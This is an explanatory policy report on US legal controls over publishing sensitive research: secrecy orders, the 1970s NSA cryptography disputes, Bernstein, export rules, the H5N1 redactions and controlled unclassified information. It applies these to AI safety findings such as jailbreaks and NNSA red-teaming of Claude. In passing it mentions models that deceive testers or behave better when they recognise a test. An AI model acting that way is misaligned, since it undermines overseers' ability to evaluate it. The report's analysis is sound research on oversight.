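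The Act provides for compensation both for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. An applicant can claim once the Patent Office tells them that it would grant a patent but for the order. If the applicant and the agency cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders the department's patent board had requested. The department had rejected ten outright. The department's agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy.

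David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney who had invented a rubber-based explosive, told the committee that he was negotiating with the United Mine Workers to finance production when a secrecy order arrived in March 1956. The order ended the union's interest. The agency behind it withdrew the order in April 1957 without ever identifying itself to Moore.

### How many orders there are

When the government's fiscal year ended in September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's counts. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that fiscal year, up from 125 in 2023 and 45 in 2020. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the usual number at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, well below the 2023 and 2024 counts.

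Figures for fiscal 2025 come from less authoritative sources. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online article evidently updated later, gives 102 new secrecy orders, 30 withdrawn and 6,543 in force. These numbers are consistent with the Patent Office's total for the previous year.

Most secrecy orders go to people who already work with the government (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). In 1979, for example, 200 of the 243 applications that received new orders already carried classification markings when they reached the Patent Office. Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order. The Patent Office counted 76 of these in the five years to 2024, with 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives the 2025 number as 18.

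Secrecy orders can also cover unclassified material. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, the Defense Department obtained 145 for export-controlled material and 94 for classified material. An AI company could therefore receive an order even if it believed its invention was too ordinary to classify, although the Federation of American Scientists (2018) notes that the government has not released the criteria it uses.

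### Two secrecy orders in 1978

Two secrecy orders in 1978 brought this system to public attention. The first covered a cipher device that George Davida, an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed to protect computers from intruders. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of academic computer science, had supported the work. Davida followed normal university practice and signed the patent rights over to a foundation, which applied for a patent in October 1977.

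On 21 April 1978 Davida, the foundation and a graduate student received a secrecy order in the post. It gave no reason, no end date and no explanation of how to appeal. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had requested the order. The university's chancellor protested to the NSF, newspapers reported the story, and on 15 June a one-paragraph notice cancelled the order.

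Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said that middle managers had requested the order by mistake, since the material was already in the open literature. Bremer, the foundation's patent counsel, wrote in a letter evidently about the same case that the foundation had not used the formal remedies and that the university's contacts had got the order lifted. Both explanations are probably right, since the order was a mistake from the start but Inman learned of it only through the press coverage.

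The second order covered a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three co-inventors. *Time* magazine reported that the device worked with telephones and citizens' band radios and cost about $100, far less than competing devices. The inventors had declined the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consultancies.

This time the NSA's director, Inman, made the decision. The agency's experts disagreed about the application in April 1978, according to a declassified NSA history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research and communications security directorates saw no reason for secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a deputy director, argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate wanted a secrecy order. Inman sided with operations and told the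 journal *Science* that where there was uncertainty, "we should err on the side of national security."

Senator Warren Magnuson asked for a hearing at which the inventors could answer the NSA, but they never got one. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the government withdrew the order on 11 October because the NSA now thought the dangers "less severe than originally perceived". The NSA did not explain why its view had changed, but Rosenblum's objection, which it had overruled in April, seems a likely reason.

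Inman later required a board of senior NSA staff to approve any request for a secrecy order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them for cipher inventions from the 1930s. The government had never applied for patents on its most sensitive inventions. The NSA still uses the Act occasionally and obtained two new orders in fiscal 2024 after four years with none.

### A warning about arms exports

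The NSA worried about academic research as well as patents. In the mid-1970s, university researchers began inventing powerful encryption methods, including public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Inman feared that foreign governments might learn their codes were weak and replace them, so the NSA would lose intelligence, and that academics might independently publish principles that American cipher machines relied on. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that the armed forces kept such machines for decades, so a published idea could weaken equipment that was expensive to replace.

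In 1977, while the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium on cryptography, it received a letter from one of its members, Joseph Meyer. He gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Meyer warned that the authors and the institute could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. The Act's regulations put cipher devices and speech scramblers on the same list as weapons and required a licence to export technical data about them.

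The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Some faculty advisers presented their graduate students' papers, so that the universities would defend them if the government sued. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says that Stanford researchers, including the public-key pioneer Martin Hellman, went ahead after consulting university lawyers. The government took no action, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written without instructions from the agency.

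The letter nevertheless raised the serious legal question of whether publishing a paper that foreigners could read counted as exporting it. If it did, authors would need the government's permission to publish. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas from private scientists. The office thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be constitutional if the rules were precise and included procedural safeguards.

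Inman disagreed with this advice and told Congress that people hire lawyers to get opinions that back a position they already hold. The government kept the opinion from the public until a House subcommittee printed it in 1980, so for nearly two years cryptographers worked under rules that the Justice Department privately considered unconstitutional.

### Control through research grants

An agency can also influence research by helping to decide who pays for it. In 1975 a researcher with ties to the NSA told the NSF that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and claimed that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work, but they did not press the point when the NSF's Fred Weingarten challenged it. Weingarten agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals, but refused any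 review that amounted to "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

Three weeks later, one of the visitors wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. John Pasta, who ran the relevant division, told his superiors that he had agreed only to technical reviews.

The dispute became public in August 1980, when the foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA public-key cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman called the next day and said the NSA wanted to fund those parts itself. Adleman refused because he had not applied to the NSA and feared losing the money if he resisted classification. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had written to the foundation about proposals from Adleman and Ronald Rivest, another RSA inventor, and warned that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security.

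The foundation approved Adleman's grant in December with a new condition. He had to report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rivest's employer, objected that this wording was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. MIT negotiated different terms before accepting Rivest's grant in September 1981. In April 1982 President Reagan's executive order on classification made grantees responsible for protecting results they believed required classification, and the 2009 order keeps that duty.

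### Voluntary review before publication

Inman wanted stronger powers over cryptography but also asked academics for a "dialogue". In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, used NSF money to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of them sought security clearances, so they could not properly assess the agency's claim that publication was dangerous, but they eventually accepted it as a working assumption. The House committee complained that by September 1980 the public members still had not received the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules.

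The Public Cryptography Study Group considered compulsory review and rejected it. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981), published in a computing journal, proposed a voluntary trial. The NSA would consult the technical societies and define which subjects it wanted to see. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the NSA would promptly return them with any proposed cuts or delays and, as far as feasible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would be free to ignore the result.

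Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real cipher systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government control.

By 1982, authors had submitted about 46 papers for NSA review. The NSA objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field then produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so authors evidently took the invitation seriously. The NSA was still dissatisfied because it reviewed papers at the same time as the journals, so a "blockbuster" result could become public before it could react.

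The law article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judges the system more harshly, stating in a heading that it "has failed". The early numbers suggest that it worked for authors who were willing to cooperate, but the group had designed it so that it could not stop a determined author. The study group did not bring about the compulsory review that Davida feared. However, the export rules remained, and the government eventually had to defend them in court.

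### *Bernstein v. United States*

While a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and in source code. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for both the paper and the code. After he sued in 1995, they said that the paper was exempt.

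Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the State Department's licensing system for encryption was an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then President Clinton was moving oversight of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 Patel found that department's regulations unconstitutional too.

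On 6 May 1999, a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the district court's ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code kept its First Amendment protection even though a computer could run it.

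The licensing system failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion and too few procedural limits. They could refuse a licence if they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The rules also let people export source code printed on paper but not the same code on a disk, which made it harder to argue that the ideas themselves were too dangerous to release.

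Fletcher confined the ruling to encryption source code as cryptographers use it, and expressed no view on object code, the machine-readable form. She wrote that the court did not hold that all software is expressive, and that much of it "surely is not". The panel also did not forbid every kind of licensing. Some later accounts summarise the decision as "code is speech", which is broader than what the panel held. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that encryption source code was mainly a tool and only occasionally a means of expression.

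The Ninth Circuit also withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The Commerce Department relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the appeals court sent the case back without a new decision. Patel dismissed the rest of the suit in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against what Bernstein planned to do. The opinion is not binding precedent, but Fletcher's reasoning can still persuade another judge, and people have since used it in arguments about AI.

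### What carries over to AI safety findings

The Invention Secrecy Act will seldom apply to alignment research, because someone who discovers a jailbreak, or evidence that a model deceives its testers, normally writes a paper rather than applying for a patent. Secrecy orders are a greater risk for companies that try to patent monitoring systems or training methods, and for academics whose universities routinely apply for patents, as Davida's did.

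A researcher can usually avoid a secrecy order by publishing before applying for a patent. Inman acknowledged that an order works only on what the inventor has not yet disclosed, and said there would have been no question of one if Davida had taken the work to a journal. Nestor points out that American law lets inventors publish and still apply within a year, and argues that a 2013 change to patent law further weakened the Invention Secrecy Act by widening this exception. An inventor who publishes first can still lose patent rights in other countries.

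Voluntary review is closer to what a government body might ask for when it arranges access to an unreleased model. Such an agreement could copy several protections that the study group gave authors, including review in parallel with a journal, reasons for any objection and an appeal to a committee on which the agency's appointees were a minority. The most important protection, an author's freedom to refuse, would be harder to reproduce. A cryptographer could ignore the NSA and keep working with the same tools, but a researcher who ignored an access broker might not get the next model, even if the agreement called the review voluntary. The condition on Adleman's grant, which tied money to a delay of up to 60 days, may be the better comparison. MIT's objection suggests that a large university can negotiate such terms more easily than a lone researcher can.

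Wallerstein also doubted that the cryptography scheme would transfer to other sciences. The scheme involved a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one agency that understood their work and rarely found a problem in it. AI safety research has far more authors and papers, and a reviewer would have to judge how a finding might affect attackers, developers and other researchers. The study group's record of two disputed papers out of 46 is therefore weak evidence about how such a scheme would treat AI findings.

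## 1982–2025: The exemption for fundamental research and controls on unclassified information

By the early 1980s, U.S. officials feared that the Soviet Union was obtaining military technology from America's open universities. The dispute over cryptography papers was part of a wider argument about whether the government should restrict unclassified research. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, to study the question.

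### The Corson report

In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies panel accepted that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, a lot of it directly relevant to military systems, but found that very little had come from universities or scientific publications. The panel worried less about what foreign visitors could read than about the know-how they might gain by working on a project for a long time.

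The panel thought that by far the largest share of university research should be completely open and that some should be classified. Between these lay a small "gray area", where it would accept limited restrictions short of classification. A project belonged there only if it met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. The technology has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
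3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also supply it have equally secure controls.

AI research easily meets the first criterion today. The fourth criterion would exclude most jailbreaks of public models from controls, because researchers in any country can find them by experimenting. It might not exclude a weakness in an unreleased model, because for some months only the developer and its testers can find it.

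Even in the grey area, the panel would have allowed only two kinds of restriction. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project it supported, but not from the university's buildings or classes. It could also require authors to submit certain manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish without making them. The panel wanted the government to keep a regular count of such restrictions, and it opposed any use of export controls in the grey area.

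The panel made these proposals because it believed that controls would slow American research and the training of new scientists. It also believed that controls could not protect information for long, because the Soviet Union had many other ways to get it. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", which meant relying on American scientists to stay ahead.

### National Security Decision Directive 189

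President Reagan turned part of this advice into policy in September 1985 with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189. It defines fundamental research as both basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, because organisations ordinarily restrict their results for commercial or security reasons.

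Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government is to classify it. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money and periodically review its awards for possible classification. If it has not classified the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

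Reagan therefore left out the panel's grey area. An official worried about an unclassified paper from a federally funded project must either classify it, which requires meeting the ordinary conditions for classification, or allow its publication. This protects researchers because classification is a drastic step. The Corson panel noted that most universities would not take on classified work.

The exception for statutes is the directive's most obvious weakness, since Congress has passed laws on exports, nuclear data and patents. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that universities had greeted the directive with relief but that it and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The ban on restrictions also covers only federally funded work. A later president could replace the directive, but later administrations reaffirmed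 it, including after the attacks of September 2001 and in 2010, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

A professor who uses an NSF grant to study deception in an openly released model is doing fundamental research as the directive defines it. If the same professor tests an unreleased model under a developer's nondisclosure agreement, the work looks more like proprietary research. The directive therefore gives the least protection to research on unreleased models, which are also the hardest for independent researchers to access.

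The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and David Relman told the National Academies that some life sciences research belongs in the grey area that Reagan dropped. Imperiale argued that the United States no longer has the technological lead it had in 1985, so it might make sense to slow the spread of dangerous information temporarily. Other participants disagreed, arguing that if other countries can produce the information themselves, the government should concentrate on countermeasures instead of secrecy.

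### How the export rules apply the exemption

Two sets of export rules can restrict research information. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover a much wider range of goods, software and technology, including many with both civilian and military uses. The EAR are more likely to matter for AI.

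The EAR apply only to information that counts as "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A report that a model cheats on tests may not count, while detailed instructions for training a model probably do. Technology subject to the rules needs a licence only if another provision requires one for that item, destination or user.

*Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, sets out two exclusions that matter to researchers. The first is for published information. Unclassified technology or software is outside the rules once anyone can get it and share it without restriction, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and files for making guns. Posting it on a public website is enough. Authors may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors,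 editors and reviewers if they intend to publish it.

The second exclusion, in section 734.8, covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that researchers intend to publish. The Commerce Department's definition of fundamental research is close to Reagan's but adds that the researchers must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". It does not require federal funding, so it can cover work that a foundation or company pays for. The wording dates from June 2016 and had not changed as of August 2026.

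The exclusion covers a project's results but not necessarily the materials used to produce them. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns its researchers that software, technical data or proprietary information they receive for a project may still be subject to control. An alignment team could therefore be free to publish its results but not to share the developer's training code with all its members.

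### How accepting limits can forfeit the exemption

Under section 734.8, researchers "intend to publish" only to the extent that they are free to do so. The rule allows three kinds of review before publication. A reviewer may check that a paper does not endanger patent rights, provided the review delays publication only temporarily. A sponsor may check that a paper does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres may also review work by their own scientists.

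A developer's request to remove its own trade secrets from a paper may fit the second kind, although a company that supplies only access to a model may not count as a "sponsor". A developer's right to veto unflattering conclusions does not fit any of them. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that they lose the exemption if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if they accept citizenship restrictions on who can join the team.

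The government can impose similar restrictions on research it funds. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives three examples: a review in which officials can block publication, limits on sharing unpublished work with people who are not US citizens, and limits on their participation. A general reminder that the government may classify the work does not count as a restriction. A review like the one the Corson panel proposed, in which officials could only suggest changes, would probably leave researchers free to publish, so the exact wording of the contract matters.

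Results that lose the exemption qualify for it again once the restrictions expire or are removed. Until then, a team may need an export licence to discuss its own results with a foreign colleague. If a team voluntarily submits a paper to government review, the work still counts as intended for publication when the team releases it in line with that review.

The exemption can disadvantage authors who withhold dangerous details. If a team under no restrictions publishes a jailbreak in full, the paper is outside the EAR, however dangerous it is. If the team publishes the general finding but keeps the working prompts private, the prompts may become subject to the rules if they count as technology or software. The National Academies describe the same risk for passages that authors remove from biology papers. The practical effect may be small, because technology not on the Commerce Control List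 can usually be exported to most countries without a licence.

Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the National Academies, argued that export controls are poorly suited to dangerous research because the rules depend on whether researchers publish and do not stop Americans in the United States from sharing information with one another. They also warned that stricter rules could lead researchers to publish quickly and skip voluntary security reviews.

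The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) offer less protection for publishing online. In September 2016 a federal appeals court found that ITAR has no general exemption for information posted on the internet without government approval. A researcher whose finding counts as technical data about a weapon therefore cannot assume that posting it will exempt it from export controls.

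### Deemed exports in a laboratory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* defines releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export". The definition excludes machine-readable object code. Permanent residents and "protected individuals" such as refugees do not count as foreign persons, but many graduate students and visiting researchers do.

A release can happen during ordinary laboratory work. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, lists reading plans or specifications, conversations, and some hands-on training as examples. The University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* explains that, under the Commerce Department's rules, a foreign person in the United States can operate controlled equipment without a licence but may need one to receive its technology or source code. By analogy,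 typing prompts into a model would not ordinarily be a deemed export, while reading its controlled training code could be. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, by contrast, restricted foreign nationals' use of the models.

The destination depends on the person's nationality, which the two sets of rules determine differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the Commerce Department uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department counts every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, as well as countries of permanent residency. The Commerce Department would therefore treat a researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian, while the State Department would treat the same researcher as both Canadian and Chinese.

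Suppose a developer gives a university team controlled source code under a nondisclosure agreement, and one member is a doctoral student whose nationality means that sharing the code with them requires a licence. The team can apply for a licence, turn down the code or keep the student away from it. If the team signs a contract that excludes students of that nationality from the whole project, it may also lose the fundamental research exemption for the results.

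### The request to redact the H5N1 papers

A dispute over bird flu research tested what the American government could do about a dangerous but unclassified result. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. The natural virus rarely infected people but had killed about 60 per cent of those who caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had also made an H5N1 virus that spread between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

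The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this request to the authors and editors on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the recommendations "non-binding" and promised a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, described the request as unprecedented.

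The board changed its position after the World Health Organization held a meeting in February 2012 and the authors revised their papers. On 29 and 30 March, the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after scientific corrections.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons for both votes. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help public health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted the paper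 would soon help surveillance, since wild viruses might evolve differently and existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time.

The National Academies list the government's inability to enforce redaction among the reasons for the reversal. NIH's director, Francis Collins, had told the board, on lawyers' advice, that it had no authority to redact manuscripts. In March the board was still calling for a secure way to share sensitive details, which it said raised complex legal questions. Without a way to share them, redaction would have kept the details from flu researchers as well as from potential attackers.

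The reversal does not show that the board's first judgement was wrong, because the papers and the evidence had changed between the two votes. It does suggest that officials could do little about an unclassified paper if its authors and editors refused to cooperate. Officials had in effect requested a restriction of the kind that Directive 189 left out, and they could not require it.

The government responded by trying to intervene earlier. A March 2012 policy required reviews of federally funded research that involved both at least one of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and at least one of seven types of experiment. Agencies could agree with researchers on limits to communication, request voluntary redactions, or make classification a condition of funding. By June 2017 no agency had reported using voluntary redaction under the policy. In April 2012 the government also removed the board's power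 to review specific experiments of this kind.

In 2012, *Nature* decided that, as a general policy, it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, asked the National Academies who would hold the withheld data, who would decide which researchers could see it, and how a university could keep it confidential. Anyone who wanted to share a dangerous jailbreak only with people building defences would have to answer the same questions.

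### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a stronger tool than the American government. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper, but no law let them do so directly. They turned to European Union export rules against the spread of weapons, which exempt basic scientific research. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he sent the paper to *Science* without a licence.

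Fouchier said his work was basic science. In CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he said his team would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", because applying would set a precedent. He applied after all on 24 April 2012, as GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012) reported. The government granted the licence that month, and his employer, the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, challenged the requirement in court.

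In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court reasoned that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and therefore went beyond basic research. It also held that judges should read exceptions to the export rules strictly, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. Fouchier had weakened his case by sometimes describing the project as a way to prevent or treat bird flu.

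An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in 2015 without deciding whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. It held that the medical centre had no case because it had already received the licence. Arms Control Law dates the decision to 15 July, while slides from the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2021), give 22 June. Fouchier got his paper published by applying under protest, but his employer therefore lost the chance to get a decision on the rule itself.

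Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that scientists and their lawyer still assumed they needed a licence and that anyone who objected would have to sue before applying for one. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent commission to advise researchers on such cases. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014 because it thought its export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen replied that neither office was independent.

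The Haarlem court's reasoning would be a problem for alignment research, much of which has the practical goal of making AI systems safer. It would be less persuasive under the American rules, because Reagan's definition includes applied research and section 734.8 does not depend on whether the researchers had a practical purpose. An American team and a Dutch team could therefore do the same experiment and need different permissions to publish it.

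### Controlled unclassified information

Federal agencies also restrict unclassified information in their own files. For years each agency used its own labels and rules, which were inconsistent and often stricter than necessary. In November 2010 President Obama's Executive Order 13556 created a single system for controlled unclassified information (CUI). The National Archives (2016) issued the detailed rule, which took effect on 14 November 2016. Its Information Security Oversight Office runs the system.

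Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), information must meet two conditions to count as CUI. The government, or someone acting for it, must create or possess the information. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or specifically permit an agency to control it. An agency head's general authority to manage the agency is not enough. The National Archives lists the approved categories in a public registry. The *CUI Guide* (2024), written for staff at GSA, the government's property and purchasing agency, states that a new category needs legal authority.

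"CUI Basic" is information whose governing law calls for protection but doesn't specify how, so a standard set of controls applies. If the law specifies controls, the information is "CUI Specified" and holders must follow those controls, which may be stricter than the standard ones or just different.

As with derivative classification, CUI remains controlled when a researcher restates it in a new paper. The researcher may share it for a purpose the government recognises as lawful, subject to any limits in the marking, but only the agency that designated the information can release it to the public, through its official process.

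The rule applies to universities only through contracts, grants, information-sharing agreements and similar arrangements. A university that accepts CUI under such an agreement generally has to protect it on its own computers according to NIST Special Publication 800-171, a security standard that covers, for example, who can log in and how to respond to a breach. A laboratory that stores everything on a shared computing cluster may need a separate system for CUI.

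Defence contracts add further duties to protect defence information, report cyber incidents, assess compliance with the NIST standard and obtain a cybersecurity certification, according to the clauses listed in UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. In November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing the certification requirement into new contracts. The government-wide rule changed less. In June 2026 it still rested on Obama's order and cited the 2015 edition of the NIST standard, while the university's list cites a later revision.

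CUI rules can conflict with Directive 189, which allows restrictions on unclassified, federally funded fundamental research only where a statute provides for them. A CUI category can instead rest on a regulation or a government-wide policy. A university could cite the directive to oppose a CUI clause that would restrict its results without a statutory basis. If it accepted the clause, it might also lose the export exemption.

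### Registry categories that an AI finding could meet

The registry's closest category for a jailbreak is probably *Information Systems Vulnerability Information*, which the National Archives describes as information that could result in "adverse effects to information systems" if left unprotected. An information system is a set of resources organised to collect, process, store or share information. A company's AI service plausibly fits that description, and so does a power company's network that a model has learned to break into. The Department of Homeland Security's version of the category also covers some information about developing technology whose release could hinder the department's objectives.

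Export-controlled information is another category of CUI. If a university team gives a government tester a technical method that is subject to the export rules, the government's copy could become CUI. Whether the team accepts publication limits may therefore affect both its need for a licence and how the agency has to handle the method. A related category, controlled technical information, covers military and space data, according to the compliance company Secureframe. It would matter mainly for defence projects.

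Evaluators may encounter proprietary business information more often than any other category, because developers who give the government an unreleased model are likely to supply confidential details about it. An evaluation report that repeated those details could need a marking even if its main conclusion contained no trade secrets. Another category, critical infrastructure, might cover a test of whether a model can attack a water system.

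None of these descriptions obviously fits a finding that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Officials might still argue that the finding reveals a vulnerability in any system that uses the model. They would have to identify the law, regulation or policy that authorised the control, and the finding would also need the required connection to the government.

### The limits of a CUI marking

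Requiring that connection excludes much AI safety research. Information in a university's own systems is not CUI unless it came from an agency or someone created or held it for one. As with ordinary classification, the rule therefore does not cover a professor's independent jailbreak of a public model, but it could cover a result from tests run for CAISI. Under brokered access, coverage would again depend largely on the agreement.

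The Code of Federal Regulations' *CUI Program Management* requires agencies to decide Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests based on a document's content and the Act's exemptions, regardless of any CUI marking. A developer's trade secrets would often stay secret anyway, because FOIA exempts confidential commercial information. FOIA also gives no general right to see a researcher's files. The National Academies note that an agency need not collect federally funded information from researchers to answer a request.

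The rule leaves whistleblower protections unchanged, so a marking cannot by itself make a lawful disclosure unlawful. Authorised holders who think a marking is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if they wish, and the agency must protect them from retaliation. The agency must also tell them when to expect an answer, but the rule sets no deadline. Holders must follow the marking until the agency decides, so a researcher with a sound objection could still miss a conference.

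## 2023–May 2026: Government tests of language models in classified settings

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing whether one of Anthropic's language models would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Several of the older secrecy rules could apply to such a test, because the testers worked for the government, they needed classified knowledge to judge the answers, and an accurate answer might be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it.

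### The nuclear tests of Claude

Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, attacking the model to see what they could make it do. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading model in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which first reported the test in November 2024. The pilot also included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. In October 2024, President Biden had told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

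Anthropic has not disclosed what the testers found, including whether Claude 3 Sonnet revealed anything dangerous or whether its successor did better. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025 the company described a safeguard that had come out of the project, but it gave no results from the red teaming.

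The NNSA had a good reason to withhold the details. Someone who asks a model how to design a weapon may get a wrong answer and usually cannot tell. If the agency published which answers were right, it would be checking them for that person, much as Judge Warren's findings did for readers of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. This reason is weaker for general findings, such as whether the newer model was harder to misuse.

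### A safeguard built from the secret tests

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency prepared the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team". The list could still be classified, since some company staff may hold clearances. But Anthropic planned to offer its approach to other developers, which suggests that the restrictions were light.

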